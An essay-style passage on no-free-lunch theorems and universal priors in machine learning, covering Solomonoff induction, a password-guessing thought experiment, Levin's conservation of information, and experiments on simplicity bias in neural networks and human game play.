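The same happens when a learner classifies bowls of oats by their temperature, colour and smell. If each feature has two values, there are eight kinds of bowl. A learner that has tasted six kinds still has to guess the other two, and all four ways of labelling them fit what it has seen. Any guess gets both kinds right under one of those four labellings, one kind right under two, and neither right under the last.

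Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. For example, he argued that cross-validation, which chooses the method that does best on data held back for testing, is no better justified than choosing the method that does worst.

The usual objection is that the theorems assume a world in which learning is impossible. Giving all histories equal weight means treating each day as a separate toss of a fair coin, so the past is no evidence about the future. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that someone who had seen a blue sky for 1,000 years would have to think a green one just as likely tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a related argument by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz that, over infinite sequences, equal weights make a person certain in advance that the world is uncomputable. So equal weighting,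 which looks like having no opinion, is a very strong belief about the world.

Wolpert answered that as many weightings of the problems favour method A as favour method B, so anyone who uses A has to show that the true weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this merely assumes equal weights again, this time over weightings. They also doubt that it makes sense to say that the universe assigns probabilities to learning problems at all. If Wolpert wants to claim that all methods are equivalent, he has to justify the weights behind the claim.

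Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker statement that doesn't require weighting the possible situations. For any method that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. Putnam's argument established this for computable predictors, and they also cite further results by Belot. For each computable learner Belot considers, there is a second that succeeds wherever the first does and in other situations too. There is also an "evil twin", which never succeeds in the same situation as the first.

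Many standard methods escape this criticism because they also take a model as input, a class of hypotheses that the user thinks suitable. They are guaranteed only to do about as well as that model allows. Given a model, we can use learning theory to explain why cross-validation is better than its opposite. This seems to be the right way to understand such methods, but the user must then supply the knowledge of the world that a universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

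### What a preference for simplicity buys

Rathmanner and Hutter think Solomonoff's method avoids the problem because it assumes only that the environment has some structure, without specifying what kind. This assumption does little harm when it is wrong. Suppose a method makes no mistakes on the simplest millionth of all problems. Since its average error over all problems must be 50%, its average on the rest must be 50.00005%, a difference an agent could hardly notice.

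*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) studies functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or no. Seven such inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. Averaged over all of them, a preference for simple functions gives no advantage. But both a neural network and a learner restricted to simple hypotheses did better than chance when the true function was fairly simple. Simple functions are too rare for these results to affect the average.

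Lattimore and Hutter proved that a learner can beat chance on average if problems follow the Solomonoff prior. They call this result "extremely weak", and their proof shows why. It establishes an advantage only when the learner knows the labels of all but a few objects in a large collection, and all the known labels are 1. The learner then guesses that the remaining labels are 1 too. The hypothesis "every label is 1" has a short program, while a rival usually needs extra bits to specify where its exceptions are. In all other cases, they prove only that the learner does no worse than chance.

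They also analyse a method that chooses the simplest labelling consistent with the labels it has seen. If N objects have labels with a complexity of k bits, and the method sees a small random share θ of them, the share of mistakes on the rest is at most about

2k / (Nθ)

With a million objects, a tenth of the labels and a complexity of 1,000 bits, this is 2%, so a modest amount of data is enough to find a simple labelling. The full bound adds constants of a few hundred bits, and the method is uncomputable.

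But the data have to be the right kind. For example, suppose each of the 16 four-bit strings, from 0000 to 1111, is labelled with its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings and their labels sees only 0s. The simplest labelling that fits is 0 for everything, which is wrong for all the remaining strings. If someone had chosen the examples by tossing coins, the learner would probably have seen both labels and found the rule. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that even the best algorithm would do well without good examples, even if problems followed the Solomonoff prior.

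### One password among a million

An agent that has to act may need much more specific information than the length of the world's description suggests. In the password game from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a terminal rewards only the right password. If the password is 20 random bits, the agent needs about 524,000 guesses on average to find it. Yet this world is simple. Its program is only about 20 bits longer than a general program for such terminals, and the agent can get from any situation to any other in about 20 keystrokes.

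Kosoy uses the password game to rule out a general guarantee that regret grows no faster than some fixed power of the world's complexity and of the number of steps between its most distant states. Some bandit problems might suggest such a guarantee. In the password game, both quantities grow in proportion to the length of the password, but the number of attempts doubles with every extra bit. A 30-bit password takes about 537 million attempts.

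The formula for information explains why guessing is so slow. Emmy learns only that the password isn't that string from her first wrong guess. All but one of the 1,048,576 possible worlds have this property, so she gains about 1.4 millionths of a bit. If the terminal instead showed her after each digit whether it was right, she would gain a full bit from every digit and make at most 20 mistakes.

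A preference for simplicity would help her if the terminal's owner had chosen something like twenty 0s. But if the password is random, every order of guessing takes equally long on average. Specific information would help far more. If she glimpsed the first ten bits over someone's shoulder, she would need only about 512 attempts on average.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, study searches in which options are tested one at a time, as when a company looks for the best mixture of drugs. They prove that if problems follow a universal prior and there are enough options, some search methods do better on average than others, which is called a free lunch. But for every method, the average number of tests needed to find the best option still grows in proportion to the number of options.

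For computable methods, the proof resembles Putnam's argument. A short program can simulate the search method on every possible problem and print one on which the method finds the best option last. This program is only slightly longer than the search method, so this worst-case problem always has some fixed share of the prior's weight.

The second obstacle, which even an uncomputable method can't avoid, is problems with one good option and no clues about where it is. Describing such a problem with N options takes only about log₂ N bits, and a universal prior gives the whole family a fixed share of its weight. Every method needs (N + 1)/2 tests on average to solve one of these problems.

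These fixed shares may be tiny. If a search method has a 100-bit program, its worst problem might have a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and with a million options the bound is then too weak to be useful. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues warn against being too gloomy. The theorem leaves room for large gains in practice, but it rules out the idea that every problem with a short description is easy to solve.

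### Why a short definition holds little information

A designer might still hope to find a short formula that, after enough computing, turns into detailed knowledge of our world. Levin ruled this out in the 1970s with a result known as conservation of information. Write K(w | A) for the length of the shortest program that produces w when it can consult A. The information that A holds about w is the number of bits that this saves:

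I(A : w) = K(w) − K(w | A)

Let A be a prior that a program of d bits can compute. If we put that program in front of the shortest program that gets w from A, the result is a program for w. Therefore

K(w) ≤ d + K(w | A) + c

where c is the length of the instructions for joining the two programs. It follows that A holds at most d + c bits about w, however long its program runs.

Hutter's lower guess for the length of a program for known physics was 16,000 bits. A computable prior with a 500-bit definition can supply at most about 500 of these, and only if those 500 bits are specifically about our world. The other 15,500 have to come from observation. The counting argument also holds for programs that can consult A, so any prior we choose can shorten fewer than one string in a million by 20 bits or more.

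Adding random bits to the calculation doesn't help, except by luck. Twenty coin tosses have a one-in-a-million chance of matching the password. In general, the chance of gaining m bits about a given target this way is at most about 2^(−m).

Goldblum and colleagues prove a similar limit for classifiers. If a dataset's labels are random, then with high probability no classifier can shorten their description by many more bits than its program contains. For example, if a billion objects have random yes-or-no labels, a classifier with a million-bit program can save at most about 0.001 bits per label, so it does hardly better than guessing.

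The Solomonoff prior needs separate treatment because the proof above requires a program that computes the prior, and no such program exists, even though the prior can be defined in a line or two. Anyone who had a complete table of its exact values could use it to solve the halting problem, so the table holds a great deal of information about certain strings.

Conservation of information fails for the uncomputable prior, because the prior's very short definition holds thousands of bits about one particular string. That string is the first 16,000 binary digits of Chaitin's number, the probability that a random program eventually halts. The digits have a complexity of about 16,000 bits, so no program much shorter than that can print them on its own. Given a table of the prior's values, a short program could calculate them all.

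This doesn't help anyone make predictions, though. When Solomonoff's mixture predicts the digits of Chaitin's number one by one, it beats guessing by no more than a fixed number of bits. The information is in the table as a whole, and extracting it would take an extra calculation. The information also concerns mathematical facts about programs. Levin later proposed, as an unprovable postulate about physics, that nothing we can easily locate in the physical world holds much information about strings with short mathematical definitions. In any case, Emmy can use only an approximation to the mixture, and the theorem applies to that approximation because it is a program.

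### Simplicity in real data

These limits would matter less if real problems were so alike that a few general assumptions covered most of what an agent has to know. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are very much alike. They trained neural networks on several collections of tables and images and used each network to compress the labels of its own data. For the images and most of the tables, the compressed labels and network, plus the code, took far less space than the original labels. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

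They also trained networks designed for image recognition on tables of data, such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, turning each column into one pixel. The tables don't resemble pictures, but the networks learned them well. A mathematical bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed came close to their actual error rates. So the design of these networks suits many kinds of data, but each network still had to learn from labelled examples of its own task.

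Even untrained networks tend to generate simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues generated ten-bit sequences from copies of GPT-2, an early language model, whose weights were set at random. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of its repeating pattern, so 0000000000 has a complexity of 1 and 0101010101 a complexity of 2. Simpler sequences were exponentially more likely, and training on text strengthened this bias.

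GPT-3, a language model from 2020, showed a similar bias toward number sequences with short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which is (2 + i) × i for i = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The bias was stronger in its larger versions.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to build learning systems. This seems right for the version with equal weights. But all their datasets come from one world, and people designed the networks after decades of experience with data from it. The experiments can't show that the same preferences would work elsewhere, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald's weaker statement implies that they would fail in some situations.

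One calculation shows that a modest amount of specific data can settle some questions. Suppose someone tests 100 million learning methods on 20,000 labelled examples and picks the best. With a probability above 99%, its error on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the test. Choosing one of 100 million methods takes only about 27 bits, and each example tests all the methods at once, whereas each attempt in the password game tests a single password. But the calculation doesn't guarantee that any method on the list is good, and the 20,000 examples have to come from the task itself.

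### Training on the output of random programs

A more direct test of general knowledge is to train a network on data that contain nothing about our world. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs run on a universal Turing machine. The networks learned to predict the output of new random programs, and what they learned carried over to some other kinds of artificial sequence.

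Peter Bloem extended the idea to real data in 2025. He trained models on the outputs of randomly chosen neural networks given random input. These models could pick up patterns in real data without having been trained on it, and larger models did this better. When he trained them further on real data, they learned faster and generalised better than models trained from scratch.

This does not contradict conservation of information, because the theorem counts only bits and ignores time. The program that generates such data is short, and random bits contain no information about English, so an agent with unlimited time gains no more from the data than from the program. A bounded agent can learn useful procedures from the data, such as how to notice a repetition and continue it, which it would otherwise have had to work out from real data. But practice with random programs cannot teach it particular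 facts, such as the French word for "bridge".

Michael Hu and colleagues measured a gain of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model with a billion parameters briefly on an artificial formal language, then on about 1.6 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of ordinary text. The model needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same accuracy, though most of the training still had to be on real text. The researchers had also found that the most useful artificial languages had nested structures like the clauses of a sentence, so part of the saving came from what people already knew about human languages.

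### People in an unfamiliar game

People also rely heavily on what they already know, as Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 with a simple video game. They made several versions that all worked the same way but hid different visual clues. In one, plain blocks of colour replaced the pictures, so players could no longer recognise a ladder or a dangerous object by sight. People took about two minutes to finish the original game, but more than 20 when some kinds of clue were hidden.

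The most important clues were fairly general. Players depended more on seeing which parts of the screen were objects, and on similar-looking things behaving alike, than on recognising particular objects. This is good evidence that broad assumptions can be very useful, but these assumptions are much more specific than anything in a universal prior. Most computable worlds contain nothing we would recognise as an object, and in many of them things that look alike have nothing else in common. The players' expectation of objects came from a lifetime in this world and from whatever evolution had built into them.
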